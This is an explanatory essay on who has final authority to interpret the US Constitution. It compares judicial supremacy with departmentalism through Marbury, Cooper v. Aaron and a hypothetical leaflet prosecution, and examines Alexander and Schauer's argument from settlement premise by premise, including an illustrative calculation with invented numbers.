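# Who Has the Last Word on a Constitution: Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism and the Argument from Settlement

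## The question and the positions

Judicial supremacy and departmentalism are rival answers to the question of whose reading of a constitution counts when officials disagree about its meaning. Under judicial supremacy, a supreme court's readings bind all other officials, including those who were not parties to the case. Under departmentalism, each branch of government (or "department", in older usage) may interpret the constitution for itself when it uses its own powers. Some countries answer the question in their constitutions. Stith, in *Securing the Rule of Law Through Interpretive Pluralism*, cites Ukraine, whose constitution makes the Constitutional Court's interpretations final and binding throughout the country. The United States Constitution has no such clause, and Americans have argued about the question for more than two centuries.

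The dispute usually starts with one person's case. Suppose Congress makes it a crime to hand out leaflets within a hundred yards of a federal building, and a jury convicts Dana Reyes of doing so. On appeal, the Supreme Court finds that the law violates the Constitution's protection of free speech and reverses her conviction. Two hundred other people are in prison or awaiting trial under the same law, and none of them was a party to her case. The president has read the Court's reasons and thinks they are wrong. Must he release the two hundred? May his prosecutors charge anyone else under the law?

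The US federal government has three branches. Congress makes federal law. The president heads the executive branch, which carries out the law. Its staff investigate and prosecute crimes and run the federal prisons. The federal courts, with the nine justices of the Supreme Court at the top, decide disputes under the law. The president can also veto a bill, which then fails unless two thirds of each house of Congress vote for it again, and he can pardon people convicted of federal crimes. The courts' distinctive power is judicial review, which allows them to refuse to give effect to a law or official act that they find contrary to the constitution.

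Hardly anyone denies that officials outside the courts have to interpret the Constitution in the first instance. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argues in *Presidential Review* that this follows from the president's duty to execute the law faithfully. That duty requires applying the law to facts, which a president cannot do before deciding what the law means. The disagreement begins when a court interprets the Constitution differently.

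### Judgments and opinions

In the Reyes case the Supreme Court issued both a judgment, which is the order reversing her conviction, and an opinion, which is the published explanation, including the Court's reading of the free speech clause. Much of the debate depends on this difference, and Hartnett (1999), in *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion*, bases a theory on it. He prints a sample trial court judgment that consists almost entirely of an order that Ann Baxter recover $300,000 from Charles Denver, with interest and costs. It ends their dispute without explaining why she won.

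Courts often decide cases without writing opinions. Hartnett counts 248 cases that the Supreme Court decided summarily over three terms in the 1990s, most of them without an opinion, compared with 274 that it decided with an opinion after hearing argument. His best example, though, is a case with several opinions. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), a man whom a divided jury had convicted asked for a new trial. Five justices wrote that the Sixth Amendment requires unanimous juries in criminal cases, and eight wrote that states must meet the same standard as the federal government. Together, those two views would have given Apodaca a new trial. But four justices thought the amendment allowed divided juries everywhere, and a fifth thought that states, though not the federal government, could use them, so a majority voted to uphold his conviction.

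According to *The Judgment Power*, an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, a final judgment binds even when it rests on a mistake of law or on facts that never happened. Once a judgment is final, some errors in it can no longer be corrected. Most other official errors remain correctable, since a court can refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute, a citizen can sue an officer who exceeds his powers, and Congress can impeach a president.

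An opinion reaches people outside the case through precedent, the practice by which courts decide like cases alike. Lower courts follow the Supreme Court's reasoning in similar cases, and the Supreme Court usually follows its own earlier opinions, though it can overrule them. So a trial judge who gets the next leaflet case will dismiss it. Whether the prosecutor was wrong to bring it is a separate question, and Merrill (1993), in *Judicial Opinions as Binding Law and as Explanations for Judgments*, places the core of the controversy there. He writes that most people agree the executive must enforce valid final judgments, but disagree about whether it must also follow the courts' understanding of the law when it deals with people who were never parties.

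### What the Supreme Court has claimed

The Court first struck down an act of Congress in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). William Marbury had asked the justices to order the secretary of state to hand over his commission as a justice of the peace. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the statute Marbury relied on gave the Court a power the Constitution did not allow, and that judges facing such a conflict must follow the Constitution. He wrote that it is "the province and duty of the judicial department to say what the law is". In the next sentence, which is quoted less often, he gave the reason that those who apply a rule to particular cases have to interpret it.

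That is a claim to judicial review. Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* argues that Marshall meant nothing more. On its account, he held that the other branches' interpretations could not bind the Court, which implies that those branches may interpret too. It adds that claiming supremacy would have been political suicide, since Congress had recently cancelled sittings of the Court and the Jefferson administration had not bothered to send anyone to argue its side. Some scholars find it implausible that Marshall would claim a power and leave everyone else free to disregard its results. But his stated reason for claiming it applies about as well to a president deciding whom to prosecute as to a judge.

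The larger claim came in 1958, in *Cooper v. Aaron*, which arose from resistance to school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. The state's governor and legislature maintained that *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which had held segregated public schools unconstitutional, did not bind them because they had not been parties to it. All nine justices signed the opinion in *Cooper*, whose text appears in Teaching American History's *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). They held that obstruction by state officials did not excuse delay by the school board. They said this was enough to decide the case, but they also answered the governor's argument. *Marbury*, they wrote, had established that "the federal judiciary is supreme in the exposition of the law of the Constitution". The interpretation of the Fourteenth Amendment in *Brown* was therefore "the supreme law of the land" and bound the states.

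The justices called these propositions settled doctrine. Blackman (2019), in *The Irrepressible Myth of Cooper v. Aaron*, studied their private papers and concluded that the propositions were not settled. Over six drafts, Justice William Brennan, the main author, relied less and less on the old cases that were supposed to support them. Blackman also finds two separate claims in the passage. The first is that the Court's reading of the Constitution is supreme law, and the second, which he calls "judicial universality", is that this reading binds people who were not parties to the case. Most writers treat the two together as judicial supremacy. Because the justices had already resolved the case when they made these claims, lawyers class them as dictum, a remark that the decision did not need.

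*Cooper* is currently read in two ways. On the narrow reading, which Blackman draws from the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, *Brown* binds as any judicial decision does, and a state official who interferes with the enforcement of a judgment, or works to undermine it, acts unlawfully. On this reading the governor acted unlawfully because he was obstructing a desegregation plan that a federal court had approved and that bound the Little Rock school board. (Tribe himself goes further, writing that the Court's interpretations also bind other government actors.) On the broad reading, officials must follow the Court's interpretation in all similar cases, even if no court has ordered them to do anything. Justice Stephen Breyer read *Cooper* this way for a practical reason. If each judgment bound only its own parties, segregationists could have insisted in good faith that the Constitution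 obliged them only one lawsuit at a time, and civil rights groups would have had to sue in one district after another.

The broad reading does not fit the text easily. Stith observes that if the Court's interpretations had the same status as the Constitution, the Court could not overturn them, yet it sometimes does. He concludes that the doctrine in effect binds everyone except the Court. It is also unclear whom the passage covers. The justices relied on Article VI, which ranks federal law above state law but does not rank the Court above the president. Their sentence about the judiciary's supremacy is not limited to states, but the case concerned a state.

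Later justices have repeated the claim to supremacy, though Blackman reports that the Court has never cited *Cooper* for the power to bind non-parties. The Court's language in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), which Hartnett quotes, was more careful. The Court said that when the other branches act against an existing judicial interpretation, it will treat its precedents with the usual respect in later cases, and "contrary expectations must be disappointed". Taken literally, this is a prediction of how judges will rule, and a president could accept it and still bring the next prosecution, expecting to lose. Critics nonetheless read it as a strong assertion of supremacy.

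### Four positions and one statute

How far, then, does the Court's word reach? The main answers form a scale, from the shortest reach to the longest:

- (a) Not even judgments bind the president.
- (b) Judgments bind the president, but opinions do not.
- (c) Opinions bind the lower courts as well, but not the other branches.
- (d) Opinions bind all officials.

Two versions of the leaflet case show where these positions differ. In the first, the Court strikes down the law, but the president thinks it is valid. In the second, the Court upholds the law and Reyes's conviction, but the president thinks the law violates free speech.

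| Position | Veto a re-enactment? | Pardon the convicted? | Decline to enforce, if the Court upheld the law? | Apply it to new people, if the Court struck it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and he may refuse to carry out Reyes's sentence | Yes, and he may refuse to release Reyes |
| (b) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but he must carry out Reyes's sentence unless he pardons her | Yes, but he must release Reyes |
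| (c) | Yes | Yes | As in (b) | As in (b), but trial judges must dismiss the new charges |
| (d) | Yes | Yes | Not because he thinks it unconstitutional | No |

A president may veto a bill or grant a pardon for any reason, and it is widely accepted that the reason may be a constitutional objection that the Supreme Court has rejected. Both powers can only block or lift a punishment, so a president who uses them on a mistaken reading of free speech puts no one in prison. Supporters of judicial supremacy can therefore accept such vetoes and pardons without giving up much.

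Enforcement is a harder case. Under (d), a president who thinks the law void must treat it as valid once the Court has upheld it. He may still bring few cases for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of prosecutors, but not because of his own reading of the free speech clause. If the Court has struck the law down, (d) requires him to stop the prosecutions at once, for the two hundred as well as for Reyes.

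Positions (b) and (c) permit the president to do the same things but differ in what they require of lower courts. Under a strict version of (b), a trial judge who agrees with the president could convict another leafleter, and the conviction would stand until a higher court reversed it. Under (c), the judge must dismiss the case at the start. Because lower courts do follow the Supreme Court, a president who holds (b) faces the consequences of (c) in practice. His independence gains him only delay where the people affected can get into court, and much more where they cannot. The law professor Burt Neuborne, whom Blackman cites as a defender of the broad reading of *Cooper*, objects that people with money and good lawyers can get a second opinion from a judge, while people without them have to live with the executive's.

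Hartnett points to hierarchy as a principled reason to bind lower courts but not the president. A higher court can issue orders to the courts below it and supervise how they carry them out, which largely explains why they follow its opinions. It has no such general command over Congress or the president. Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer, the legal philosophers whose defence of *Cooper* Hartnett was answering, use the same comparison to argue that if judges can properly follow rulings they think wrong, so can other officials.

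At the other end of the scale, Michael Stokes Paulsen defends (a), describing the president's interpretive power as "fully coequal and independent". *The Merryman Power and the Dilemma of Autonomous Executive Branch Interpretation* (Paulsen 1993) takes its name from an 1861 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a prisoner before a judge, and Abraham Lincoln refused to obey it. Paulsen holds that a president may likewise refuse to carry out a decree that he concludes is contrary to law. He challenges the middle positions as inconsistent because they treat the president's reading as being as good as the Court's, yet require it to give way as soon as the Court attaches an order to its reading.

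The usual reply is that deciding cases is the courts' power, as vetoing bills is the president's. A president who ignores an opinion is interpreting the Constitution for the purposes of his own job, but one who ignores a judgment is taking over the job of the courts. A court cannot decide a case if its judgment binds only those who agree with it. That seems right, and most departmentalists accept it. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy the Supreme Court?* (2025) identifies (b) as the dominant strand of departmentalism and adds that no president has defied a judgment of the Supreme Court. Lincoln's refusal is not an exception, because Taney had issued the writ in a circuit court case.

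### Two kinds of departmentalism, and three doctrines that are neither

The scale measures how far a court's reading binds others. It doesn't cover what effect the other branches' readings have, and departmentalists disagree about that. Stith, borrowing a division from Mark Tushnet, distinguishes a version based on separate spheres from one based on mutual checking. With separate spheres, each branch is final within its own area and no other branch may review it. In the strictest form, Congress's judgment that the leaflet law is constitutional would be final, and the Court could not strike it down. France has a milder arrangement, in which the Constitutional Council reviews statutes and the Council of State reviews regulations.

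With mutual checking, the branches review one another. The Court may refuse to apply the leaflet law, the president may review the Court's reading when he decides whom to prosecute, and Congress may review it when it legislates. Stith prefers this kind, arguing that a court that needs other interpreters to cooperate has a reason to persuade them. Most of the American debate is also about this kind, since nearly everyone in it takes judicial review for granted.

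Both kinds of departmentalism differ from legislative supremacy, under which the legislature has the last word and courts must apply its statutes whatever they think of them. Departmentalists object to having any supreme interpreter, whether court or legislature. Popular constitutionalism, which Stith associates with Larry Kramer and with Tushnet, gives the people final control over the constitution's meaning. Its supporters often side with departmentalists in practice, for example when an elected president resists unelected judges in the public's name, but the two groups disagree when public opinion conflicts with the law. Stith worries that an unchecked popular right to say what the Constitution means could become a right to ignore it.

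Nullification is the doctrine that a state may declare a federal law void, on the theory that the states made the Constitution as a compact and kept the right to judge breaches of it. Its founding texts are the Kentucky and Virginia Resolutions of 1798, which Thomas Jefferson and James Madison wrote against federal laws that punished criticism of the government. Nullification concerns disputes between the states and the federal government, whereas departmentalism concerns disputes among the branches of one government, and a person can hold either view without the other. Madison accepted a version of departmentalism but in the 1830s denounced nullification by a single state as unconstitutional. The courts have rejected nullification whenever it has come before them. Arkansas's position in 1958 was close to nullification, so a president who declines to follow a court's opinion is not simply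 repeating what the state's governor did.

Someone can therefore consistently accept judicial review and reject judicial supremacy. Such a person thinks that the Court was entitled to refuse to give effect to the leaflet law, that Reyes must go free, and that every later leafleter who reaches a court should win there. She also thinks that the president may read the free speech clause for himself when he decides whether to sign the next bill or bring the next charge. Marshall's argument for judicial review was that judges must interpret the Constitution because they must decide cases. The same reasoning applies to every official who has to act under the Constitution, and it does not establish whose reading should prevail when their readings conflict.

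Citing *Cooper* does not close that gap. As Executive Functions notes, a departmentalist would reply that the Court's statement that its interpretations bind everyone is itself an interpretation of the Constitution. Only someone who already accepts judicial supremacy has to treat it as authoritative. Likewise, a president cannot prove his independence by announcing it. Any justification for supremacy has to come from outside the Court's own opinions. The best-known attempt is Alexander and Schauer's argument that law exists in large part to settle what people are to do, and cannot do so while every official remains free to reopen the question.

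## The argument from settlement, premise by premise

Alexander and Schauer (1997), in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation*, defended *Cooper* at a time when, by their account, scholars and officials had largely agreed not to take it at face value. Half a dozen published responses followed, most of them hostile, and Alexander and Schauer (2000), in *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, answered them. Schauer has since died. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, restates the argument in a memorial essay, together with the qualifications that the two of them had added. Across the three texts it has six steps:

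1. People who live together disagree about what to do, and often about what morality requires.
2. The distinctive function of law is to settle such disagreements, so that people can act together while they go on disagreeing.
3. A settlement works only if it gives people a reason to follow it that does not depend on its being correct.
4. A constitution is a settlement of this sort, and a more lasting one than a statute because it is harder to change.
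5. When people disagree about what the constitution means, the questions it had settled are open again.
6. So the reasons for obeying a constitution that one thinks mistaken are also reasons for obeying an interpretation of it that one thinks mistaken.

None of the six steps is about courts. To get from them to *Cooper*, Alexander and Schauer must also show that settlement needs a single interpreter and that the Supreme Court should be that interpreter. Peabody (1999), in *Nonjudicial Constitutional Interpretation, Authoritative Settlement, and a New Agenda for Research*, treats these as separate claims, each open to criticism. If the six steps fail, it hardly matters which institution settles constitutional questions.

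### Disagreement and the function of law

Alexander and Schauer think settlement is valuable both when a disagreement has no right answer, such as whether to drive on the left or the right, and when it concerns something people care about deeply, such as whether the state should have an official church. In both cases, people who each act on their own view get in one another's way. Most of them may be better off with a common rule that some of them dislike, which they can follow without changing their minds.

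Alexander also explains why a law that told people only to act rightly would be useless. Everyone would agree with it, but the original disputes would continue as disputes about what it required. A useful law has to be more specific, and any specific rule will give the wrong answer in some of the cases it covers. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, slows down a careful driver on an empty road. Even the best possible set of laws would therefore give wrong answers in some cases, and people who obeyed only the laws they agreed with would lose much of the benefit of having them.

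Some critics think this undervalues argument. Mark Tushnet values public debate about the Constitution for its own sake and thinks too much emphasis on settlement would cut it short. Alexander and Schauer reply that Britain, New Zealand and Israel, which have no single written constitution, have had flourishing debates about the same moral questions. They also distinguish obeying from agreeing. A driver can keep to 55 while denouncing any limit below 70, and an official can follow the Court's reading of the free speech clause while campaigning against it. That seems a fair answer to the charge that judicial supremacy would silence people, but it leaves open whether officials would put much effort into constitutional arguments they could never act on, and Peabody doubts they would.

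Peabody also thinks that Alexander and Schauer let settlement, which he agrees matters, defeat every other value. One of those values is the conflict among the branches that the separation of powers relies on to protect liberty. Alexander and Schauer reply that engineers should not design a car's brakes to maximise speed, even though speed matters, and that law likewise need not supply the flexibility and creativity that other institutions can provide. The comparison suits the parts of a constitution that restrain people. But a constitution also creates offices and hands out powers, and its drafters may divide those powers so that officials will contest one another's decisions. The two sides disagree in part about whether the US Constitution is mainly a restraint.

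### Reasons that do not depend on being right

A customer follows a pharmacist's advice to take two tablets because two is the right dose, so the reason disappears if the pharmacist has made a mistake. A driver in France still has a reason to keep to the right even if the left would have been a slightly better choice. Legal philosophers call the driver's reason content-independent, because it does not depend on whether the rule is correct.

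Coordination partly explains such reasons. Once others are following the rule, anyone who departs from it causes trouble, whatever the rule's merits. But coordination cannot be the whole explanation for the leaflet law, where one reading of the free speech clause may be much better than another. In such cases, Alexander and Schauer point to the balance of errors over time. A driver who always stops at red lights will sometimes wait at an empty crossroads, but one who stops only when he thinks it necessary will eventually misjudge. Someone can therefore have good reason to follow a rule every time, even when it is mistaken, if his own judgment would be wrong more often.

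The arguments from coordination and from the balance of errors need different evidence. Coordination would be worth having even if the rule-maker had chosen at random, but the balance of errors favours obedience only if the rule-maker does better across all cases than the people who have to obey would do by themselves.

Greene (2006), in *Against Interpretive Obligation (To the Supreme Court)*, thinks the argument fails here. Alexander and Schauer had written that the possibility of error does not undermine a ruling's authority, since all legal settlements claim authority over people who think them mistaken. Greene points out that claiming authority is different from having it. He denies that people have even a weak general duty to obey the law, and he thinks the case for following the Court's readings fails for similar reasons. If he is right about the law, step 6 gives the Court's interpretations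 no authority, because it can give them only as much as the law already had. Departmentalists may not want to go that far, since many of them base their own case on officials' duty to the Constitution. They can more easily accept his remark that officials swear to support the Constitution, not another branch's interpretation of it.

Alexander and Schauer's fallback argument is that even if law gives nobody a moral reason to obey, lawmakers may still have good reason to teach obedience and punish disobedience, because people who disobey in good faith will usually be wrong. An authority may therefore be right to demand obedience from someone who is right to refuse it, which Schauer called the asymmetry of authority. They used this idea to allow that Lincoln could have been right to resist *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied citizenship to Black Americans. But while the fallback may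 justify the Court in demanding that a president follow its opinions, it gives the president no reason to follow them beyond whatever penalties he faces.

The evidence is mixed on how far people treat law as content-independent in practice. In *Ambivalence about the Law*, Schauer looked at American officials who had broken the law and found that the public's condemnation of them was closely tied to its view of what they had done. Alexander and Schauer, however, cite the Supreme Court's decisions against New Deal laws in the 1930s and against school prayer in the 1960s, which were extremely unpopular but whose authority few people denied. The two findings may be compatible if people accept the Court's authority in general but are slow to blame an official who breaks the law for a cause they support.

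### From a mistaken constitution to a mistaken reading

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that it usually matters more that a legal rule "be settled than that it be settled right". Alexander and Schauer quote him with approval and think the Constitution supports his view. Its text settles, among other things, whether the country may have an established church and whether courts may force criminal defendants to testify. Reasonable people could disagree about both questions, but most of them don't try to reopen either one.

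Alexander and Schauer's main example is the Twenty-Second Amendment, which bars a president from being elected more than twice. Bill Clinton, then in his second term, might have thought that voters should be free to choose him again, but he would still have had a reason not to run. If he accepted that reason, they argue, he should also have refused to sign a new Communications Decency Act, a law against indecent material online, that plainly contradicted a recent and unanimous Supreme Court ruling on free speech. By the same argument, a president would have to veto a new leaflet law that he and both houses of Congress believed to be valid. This demands more of the president than dropping prosecutions, because supporters of judicial supremacy can usually leave the veto to him.

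The two halves of the example differ in how much the text settles. The text limits presidential terms in words that hardly anyone needs a court to explain. The free speech clause does not mention the internet, so whatever settlement there is comes from the Court's opinion. Alexander and Schauer admit that clauses like the one on presidential terms are a biased sample, and that most constitutional disputes concern matters on which the text settles little. Their examples are school prayer, single-sex colleges, capital punishment and evidence that the police obtain without a warrant. The question is why an official should treat a Court opinion on one of these subjects as he treats the amendment on presidential terms.

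One reason they give is that a mistake of interpretation is easier to live with than a mistake in the constitution itself. An official who obeys a constitutional rule he finds immoral accepts a moral error, but one who obeys what he thinks is a misreading may be accepting only a legal error, and may even prefer the Court's rule to the one the framers wrote. Then, they say, settlement seems clearly more valuable than getting the text right.

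Most people who think that the Court has misread the Constitution also dislike the result, however. Alexander and Schauer appeal to what would happen if each official could act on that dislike. A police officer who disagreed with the law on search warrants would skip the warrant whenever he thought he could get away with it. State legislatures that wanted organised prayer in schools would bring it back. Alexander and Schauer think that settlement should still prevail, at least from the point of view of someone designing the institutions. This is a strong argument against letting every police officer decide, but a weaker one against letting a president or Congress decide, since there are few of them, and they act in public and usually take legal advice.

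Errors in constitutional rulings are also harder to correct than errors in statutory ones. Kozel (2019) quotes the Supreme Court's statement in a 1997 case that precedent is "at its weakest" in constitutional cases, because only an amendment or a later decision of the Court can change such a ruling. Congress, by contrast, can rewrite a statute that the Court has misread. Kozel objects, however, to giving statutory precedents extra weight, since the reasons for respecting past decisions are general ones. Alexander and Schauer treat the difficulty of amendment as evidence that the drafters valued stability over flexibility. But that difficulty makes mistaken readings last longer as well as sound ones, so by itself it does not seem to favour either side.

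Alexander and Schauer conceded in 1997 that a settlement might be so bad that having none would be better, and they described the duty to follow the Court as one that stronger reasons can override. In *Ducking Dred Scott*, Sherwin finds the rest of the argument at least potentially persuasive but objects that a duty of this kind is no longer a rule. If each official may disregard a ruling he judges wrong enough, other people cannot rely on him to follow it, and the benefits of settlement depend on that reliance. Alexander and Schauer accept that settlement needs a strong rule. They answer, again relying on the asymmetry of authority, that the Court may rightly claim absolute obedience even though the person it addresses may sometimes rightly refuse.

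Alexander and Schauer later disagreed about what to do with rulings that misread the Constitution but improve on it. As Alexander remembers, Schauer was more comfortable with enforcing them. Alexander suggested that once the Court recognises such a mistake, it should announce that it will follow the ruling for a limited number of years, giving Congress and the states time to amend the text.

Hartnett rejects the move from the Constitution to the Court's opinions because, on his theory, only a judgment settles anything, and only for its own case. Alexander and Schauer reply that a reason always covers more than the case it explains. If a court rules for a protester because people have a right to protest in public parks, it has announced a rule that covers other protesters in other parks. They add that in one recent year the Supreme Court gave full consideration to 94 cases and turned away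 7,015 others, which would be very inefficient if its main job were deciding cases. They concede that to do the job they have in mind, the Court would have to write clearer rules and decide fewer cases without a majority opinion. In *Apodaca*, a jury case, the justices' views on each question supported one outcome but their votes produced another, so the case would be a poor guide for an official who wanted to know what the Court had settled.

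Greene attacks the analogy. Law covers less than morality does, and it leaves people to work out for themselves the moral questions it does not regulate. In the same way, he argues, courts enforce less than the whole Constitution and leave other officials to work out some of its meaning. This division of labour does not show that those who administer the law have settled every moral question, or that courts have settled every constitutional one. The argument is persuasive for clauses that courts enforce only in part. It helps less in the leaflet case, where the Court has answered the exact question the president faces.

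Some supporters of the argument do not base it on good consequences. *Alexander's Constitutionalism* (2018), which defends a modified version of Alexander's view, argues that constitutional settlement has value in itself when it concerns moral rights. A court that strikes down a law for violating such a right publicly recognises that the state has a duty to honour it, whatever the state would prefer. This gives officials a reason to respect a ruling like the one that freed Reyes. It seems to give them much less reason to respect a ruling that wrongly denies a right, and the settlement argument is most needed for rulings of that kind.

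### Why no text can appoint its own interpreter

Hartnett and other critics also objected that the Constitution does not name the Supreme Court as its supreme interpreter, and that the historical evidence indicates its framers did not intend the Court to have that role. Alexander and Schauer accept this, saying they have no reason to doubt the evidence, and are even willing to assume that the Constitution rules out judicial supremacy. They still maintain that their argument applies to the United States as it is.

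They ask us to suppose that Article VI had made the Supreme Court's interpretations final and binding on every judge and official in the country, much as Ukraine's constitution does for its Constitutional Court. Somebody would still have to interpret that clause. A president might read "final" as meaning final for the parties to the case. If the Court told him he was wrong, he could ask why its reading of this clause should bind him, and the only answer in the text would be the clause in dispute. Adding another clause about who interprets the first would raise the same problem, and so on without end.

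Ludwig Wittgenstein used an arrow to make the same point. A driver who sees an arrow on a sign follows the tip and not the tail because of a custom, which he could not have learned by looking at the arrow. Alexander writes in *Telepathic Law* that "No set of symbols self-declares the code that it is". The Constitution requires two witnesses for a treason conviction, and Alexander and Schauer imagine someone reading it in "Conglish", where "two" stands for the number 3. Nothing on the page could prove him wrong. He is wrong because Americans have always read the document as English.

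The example sounds frivolous, and the authors admit that for clear words the point is more formal than practical. But they cite clauses that courts have openly read contrary to the text. The Eleventh Amendment limits lawsuits against a state by citizens of "another State", and the Court has extended it to lawsuits by a state's own citizens. The Court has also said that the ban on state laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts" should not be read literally. Despite these readings, Americans went on treating the rest of the Constitution as law. An explicit grant of supremacy to the Court might likewise have come to mean less than its words suggested.

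Alexander and Schauer call rules preconstitutional if they determine what counts as the constitution and whose reading of it counts. These rules have force because people accept them now. They are logically prior to the constitution, though they may be newer. Alexander and Schauer connect them with what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the rule of recognition, the accepted practice by which a society identifies its law.

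To show how much depends on acceptance, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer drew up a constitution that made them its supreme interpreters. It would take effect once they had signed it and a notice of the signing had appeared in the journal *Constitutional Commentary*. Their article in that journal served as the notice, and a footnote confirmed that they had signed. The document had met its own conditions for being the Constitution of the United States, but it had no authority because nobody accepted it. On their view, the text of 1787 has authority because Americans accept it today. If people today decide whether the text binds them, they also decide whether the framers' intentions do, so Alexander and Schauer lose little by giving up the historical argument. They give James Madison's opinion on judicial supremacy only as much weight as his reasons for it deserve, as they would Plato's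 or John Locke's. They apply the same test to evidence on their own side, and would not rely on a discovery that all fifty-five members of the constitutional convention had favoured judicial supremacy.

The rule in *Cooper* can therefore become part of American constitutional law without a formal amendment. The Court proposed it in 1958, and if Americans accept it, it has the same standing as the written document. The authors think most Americans have accepted it.

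The regress argument shows that neither side can win by quoting the text, but it gives no support to judicial supremacy in particular. If a country's officials and citizens accepted that each branch reads the constitution for itself, departmentalism would be the preconstitutional rule, with just as much authority. The question is then what people have accepted, or what they ought to accept, and Greene complains that Alexander and Schauer move back and forth between the two. He thinks it highly contestable that Americans have accepted so strong a role for the Court's precedents. Alexander and Schauer's 1997 article is awkward for them here, since it described a consensus among scholars and officials against taking *Cooper* at face value. Perhaps the general public accepts the rule and the specialists do not. If so, someone has to say whose acceptance counts. In a later article that Alexander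 summarises, he and Schauer argued that acceptance by officials alone would not be enough, because citizens who did not share it would see the officials as a gang of muggers.

The same later article makes the regress harder to stop. The authors argue that people who agree on the words of the Constitution but interpret them by different methods have accepted different constitutions. The difference would be obvious if the text were translated into a language with a separate word for each meaning. This argument supports step 5, because it shows how little a shared text can settle alone. But it also applies to the Supreme Court's opinions, which are texts that officials with different methods may read differently.

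### What the facts would have to be

If the question is which rule people ought to accept, it matters how well each rule works. In 1997 Alexander and Schauer called their inquiry "neither empirical nor historical", but in 2000 they took this back and said they regretted it. They kept the claim that neither text nor history can answer the question by its own authority, which is a point of logic. But they agreed that anyone comparing institutional designs needs evidence, including historical evidence, about how people behave under them. They did not have that evidence, and they said their critics did not have it either. Alexander repeats the admission in 2026.

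Sherwin says that a rule of obedience is justified if the benefits of obeying the Court exceed the harm its errors will cause. Evidence would have to show that they do, but she is willing to assume it. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much she is assuming.

Suppose a constitutional clause poses a yes-or-no question. The president and Congress each read it correctly with probability 0.7, and a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Suppose instead that a single interpreter, who is right with probability 0.65, binds them both.

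| | Each branch reads for itself | One interpreter binds both |
|---|---|---|
| Both act on the right reading | 49% | 65% |
| They disagree | 42% | 0% |
| Both act on the wrong reading | 9% | 35% |
| Average share of wrong readings | 30% | 35% |

The single interpreter makes more mistakes than either branch and leaves everyone wrong at the same time nearly four times as often. Its only advantage is that it ends disagreement.

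To compare the two arrangements, count the ordinary harm of both branches acting on a wrong reading as 1, and the harm of one branch doing so as 0.5. The expected harm from errors is then 0.30 when the branches read for themselves and 0.35 when one interpreter binds them. Two other costs need to be added. Let *c* be the cost of each disagreement, such as litigation and uncertainty. Let *s* be the extra cost when everyone is wrong at once, so that nobody in power is acting on the right reading. Separate reading costs 0.30 + 0.42*c* + 0.09*s* in total, and the single interpreter costs 0.35 + 0.35*s*. The single interpreter is better only if

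0.42*c* > 0.05 + 0.26*s*.

The left side is the harm from conflict that the single interpreter prevents. On the right, 0.05 is the harm from its lower accuracy, and 0.26*s* is the added harm from its making everyone wrong together more often. The settlement argument is most persuasive when *s* is zero. In that case *c* only has to exceed about 0.12, so a less accurate interpreter is worth having even when a disagreement does about an eighth as much harm as a shared mistake. If *s* is 1, meaning that a shared mistake does twice the ordinary harm, *c* has to exceed about 0.74.

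Raising the interpreter's accuracy to 0.7, the same as each branch's, removes the extra errors, but 0.42*c* must still exceed 0.21*s* for a single interpreter to be the better choice. The interpreter would have to be right 91 per cent of the time to bring the chance of everyone being wrong together down to 9 per cent, the same as with two separate readers.

The invented numbers for accuracy are the most difficult to replace with facts, because people who disagree about the Constitution will also disagree about which readings were correct. Researchers could count how often an institution has reversed itself. If it has held both that a clause forbids something and that the clause permits it, it was wrong at least once, unless the meaning of the clause changed in between.

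The result also depends on whether the branches make the same mistakes, as a president and a Congress of the same party might well do. If they disagreed in only 21 per cent of cases, with each still right 70 per cent of the time, both would be wrong in 19.5 per cent. With *s* at 1, *c* would then have to exceed about 0.98, because the single interpreter would have less conflict to prevent.

The harm done by conflict varies widely from clause to clause. If officials disagreed about whether a president could serve a third term, two people might claim the office at once. A president who vetoes a bill for constitutional reasons that the Court has rejected causes almost no conflict. In the leaflet case, the harm would depend on how long people spent in jail before a judge dismissed the charges and on how many others stopped handing out leaflets in the meantime. Alexander and Schauer want one rule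 for all clauses, so their argument works only if the average harm is high.

The value of *s* depends mostly on how hard it is to correct a shared mistake. Greene thinks it is very hard under judicial supremacy, since amendments are rare and the Court is unlikely to reconsider a ruling that other officials do not feel free to challenge. Alexander and Schauer would still let officials challenge a ruling by criticising the Court as loudly as they like. They also tentatively favour letting the Court overrule a precedent that it finds both mistaken and harmful, while admitting that this sacrifices some settlement. A broader power to overrule would lower *s*, but it would also bring back some of the uncertainty that the single interpreter was supposed to remove. The interpreter in these calculations need not be a court, since a committee of Congress with the same accuracy would produce the same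 figures.

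## Does settlement need a single interpreter, and must it be a court?

If all that matters is having a single interpreter, a committee of Congress could settle constitutional disputes as well as a court. Choosing the Supreme Court requires a further argument, and Alexander and Schauer write that every critic except Sherwin accused them of moving too quickly from the need for settlement to the Court.

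Hardly anyone wants each of the fifty states to have its own version of the free speech clause. Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, argued in a 1986 speech that state as well as federal officials could treat a Supreme Court decision as binding only in the case it decided. Alexander and Schauer point out that none of their critics followed him, except possibly Hartnett. The serious alternatives to the Court are Congress, the president, and some arrangement in which all three share the work of interpretation.

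### What settlement competes with

Tushnet and Peabody objected that a constitution does more than settle disputes, and Alexander and Schauer answered that nobody designs a car's brakes for speed. That comparison works only if settling disputes is the special function of constitutional law, as stopping is of brakes. They defend this premise with Tushnet's own example. He wanted Americans to centre their public debate on the Constitution's preamble and the Declaration of Independence, neither of which has the force of ordinary law. Alexander and Schauer reply that a country can have a text to argue about without making it law, as the writings of Confucius show. A constitution that people treat as law must differ from such texts, and they think it does so by limiting what the argument can lead to.

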